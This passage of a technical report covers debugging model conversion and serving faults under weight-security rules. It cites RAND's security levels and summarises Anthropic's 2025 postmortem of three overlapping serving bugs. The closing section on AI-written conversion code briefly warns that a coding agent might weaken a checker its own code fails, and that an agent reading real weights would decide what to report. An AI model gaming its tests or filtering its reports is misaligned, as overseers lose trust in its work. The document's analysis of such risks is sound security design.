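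Statistics can also show that a resumed run differs from the original for reasons other than a bug. Xin resumed a training run under new layouts, and the final model differed from the original even though the resharding was exact. A switch 10 percent of the way through training changed the predictions about 35 percent as much as a new random seed would have, and a switch at 84 percent changed them about 2 percent as much. Changing one weight by the smallest possible amount had the same effect as the new layout. An engineer who suspects the resharding program can therefore make the same tiny change in a control run and check whether the resharded run differs by more. The engineer should compare the runs early, before the differences spread. In runs that differed from the start, nearly all the first changes in routing occurred at near-ties, but by step 128 they had spread to most routing decisions.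 These were small models without tensor or pipeline parallelism, so the percentages may not hold at a larger scale.

How long it takes to add a statistic depends on the rules. At Level 3, engineers may run their own diagnostic programs under the output limit. At Level 4, each new statistic must go through signing and RAND's 24-hour wait. A company would do well to include a generous set of statistics in the first approved version and leave most of them switched off.

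If the statistics suggest a cause but don't confirm it, engineers can rebuild the failing operation outside the protected setup. They fill a tensor of the right shape with random numbers, put an outlier of the reported size in the reported place, and run just that operation on the new chip. If it fails there too, they can debug it freely and send the example to the vendor. None of this needs special approval, because the example contains no real weights. However, some faults won't reproduce without the surrounding operations.

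The last resort is supervised work on an isolated network, where engineers may examine the real weights and activations directly. RAND calls this costly but gives no price. Permissions expire and need renewal. Even here, most investigations would concern one layer's activations, and engineers would seldom have reason to look at the weights. The SL5 draft forbids interactive sessions in a weight enclave, so engineers would have to submit each diagnostic program for signing. An investigation that takes an afternoon of trial and error elsewhere could therefore take many rounds of review.

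### Anthropic's three serving faults

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes in unusual detail three faults that overlapped in August and September 2025. The company serves one family of models on Amazon's Trainium, NVIDIA GPUs and Google TPUs.

| Fault | Introduced | Fixed or rolled back | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short requests sent to servers set up for very long texts | August 5 | September 4 | Worse answers |
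| Wrong setting on TPU servers | August 25 | September 2 | Stray Thai or Chinese characters, syntax errors in code |
| Compiler bug in choosing the next token | August 25 or 26 | September 4 (Haiku 3.5), September 12 (Opus 3) | The most probable token sometimes dropped out |

The first fault at first affected 0.8 percent of requests to the Sonnet 4 model. A routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic then raised that to 16 percent in the worst hour, on August 31. About 30 percent of Claude Code users in this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. The fix didn't reach every cloud platform until mid-September.

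Users began complaining in early August, and Anthropic opened its investigation late that month. According to its log of the incident, *Model output quality* (2025), the company had found the causes and put mitigations in place by September 12, which was 38 days after the first fault appeared.

Anthropic's usual checks include benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks and a first release to a small group. They missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake and partly because the evaluations were too noisy. The symptoms also differed between platforms, so the reports looked like random variation. Anthropic has since added a test for unexpected characters and developed evaluations that better distinguish working versions from broken ones. It also planned to run quality checks continuously on its production systems. Only this last measure is aimed at a fault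 like the first, where the model was fine but requests went to the wrong place.

The compiler bug's history goes back to December 2024, when Anthropic noticed that its TPU software sometimes dropped the most probable token. The model computed probabilities in bfloat16, but the compiler ran some operations in float32, so two parts of the program could rank different tokens highest. Engineers added a workaround. In August 2025 they corrected the precision problem and removed the workaround, which had been hiding a second bug. An operation that quickly finds the most probable tokens could return completely wrong results, but only with certain batch sizes and model configurations. The failure also depended on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were on.

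Engineers reduced the problem to a short program that gave correct results on a CPU, and sent it to the compiler's developers. Anthropic switched to an exact version of the operation, even though it was slightly slower.

None of the three diagnoses, as published, needed weight values. One fault was in the choice of server, one in a server setting, and one in a compiler that failed on a small example. Anthropic doesn't say whether anyone looked at the weights, so engineers may have done so. Privacy rules did limit when engineers could read conversations that users had not sent in as feedback, and those conversations contained the examples they needed to reproduce the faults. A pipeline that hides weights should at least let engineers rerun the exact input that failed.

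Anthropic could not reproduce the compiler bug on Sonnet 4 but rolled back the change there anyway. A rollback is a sensible first response to a failing pipeline because it requires neither a diagnosis nor access to the weights. It works only while the previous version is still approved and the old chips are still running.

### New chips and their vendors

A new accelerator may lack confidential computing, may exist only in the vendor's lab, and may have software that only the vendor's engineers can fix.

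RAND requires confidential computing at Level 4 only "when available", so a company could run real weights on a chip without it if the chip is inside the protected setup and meets the other rules. The SL5 draft has stricter requirements for the chips themselves, and an early version of a chip would probably not meet them.

The case is clearer when the chip is still at the vendor's site. RAND's Level 3 requires a company to keep its weights in a few centrally managed places, on machines that no other organization shares, and to give no outside service access to them. Any supplier whose staff could reach sensitive material must also have security comparable to the company's own. Sending a frontier model to a vendor's laboratory for a parity test would break the first of these rules and probably the others. The company therefore has to start the port with substitutes and wait until the chips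 arrive before using the real weights.

Vendor engineers can do much of their work on those substitutes, but a model with random weights still reveals how many layers and experts the real one has and how large they are. A later RAND report on protecting the methods behind AI models explains that such design details are harder to guard than weights because they also exist in code, documents and people's memories, and can leak through a conversation or a visible screen. A company that wants to hide its architecture could give the vendor an open model of similar size, or single operations with the right shapes but no information about how they fit together. Single operations reveal less but can miss faults that arise when a compiler merges operations.

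Once the chips are in the protected setup, the vendor's staff can no longer work at the machine. The company runs the parity test and sends the vendor a small reproduction of each new fault. If the company can't reproduce a fault this way, it can wait for better software or keep serving the model on its old hardware. Both options are expensive when the company has already paid for the chips, and the pressure to make an exception would be greatest then.

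### Conversion code written by AI agents

AI agents can also write converters and ports, which might let a pipeline keep up with new models. Neither humans nor agents need the weights to write this code. An agent can write and test it outside the protected setup, using substitutes for the weights, and then submit it for the same review as human-written code.

The code still needs thorough testing, since many of the programs that Claude Code ported to TPUs for Sun, Uchôa and Assunção failed without an error message. Agents also make review the bottleneck. If an agent submits ten changes a day and two people each spend two hours reviewing every change, review takes 40 hours a day, or five full-time reviewers. RAND insists that nobody may bypass the two approvals, so reviewers who fall behind can only approve changes more slowly or read them less carefully.

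A company can reduce the code that needs this attention by having an agent write only a list of instructions for a small approved program, much like the conversion rules in Hugging Face's Transformers. The program would only be able to copy, rename, split, join and transpose tensors. A mistake in the instructions could put a tensor in the wrong place, which a test with dummy weights would reveal, but the instructions couldn't open a network connection or change the output destination. This fits RAND's advice that code with access to the weights should offer only simple forms of access and use as little outside software as possible. A model that needs a new operation, as ERNIE 4.5 VL did in Transformers, would still require a full review.

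The agent that writes a converter shouldn't also write or edit its checker, since it could repeat the same misunderstanding in both, or weaken a test that its own code fails. A second agent built on the same model may not help much, because it may make the same mistakes. For a new architecture, a person could write the list of where each tensor belongs, which is short enough to compare line by line with the model's definition.

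A company might also want to let an agent inspect the real weights inside the protected setup and report only its conclusion, which would save engineers time on faults that depend on real values. But the agent would have the direct read access that the rules deny to people, and it would decide what to write in the report. At Level 3, it could run under the same output limit as an engineer's own program. At Level 4, it would count as unreviewed code, because it writes new commands as it runs.
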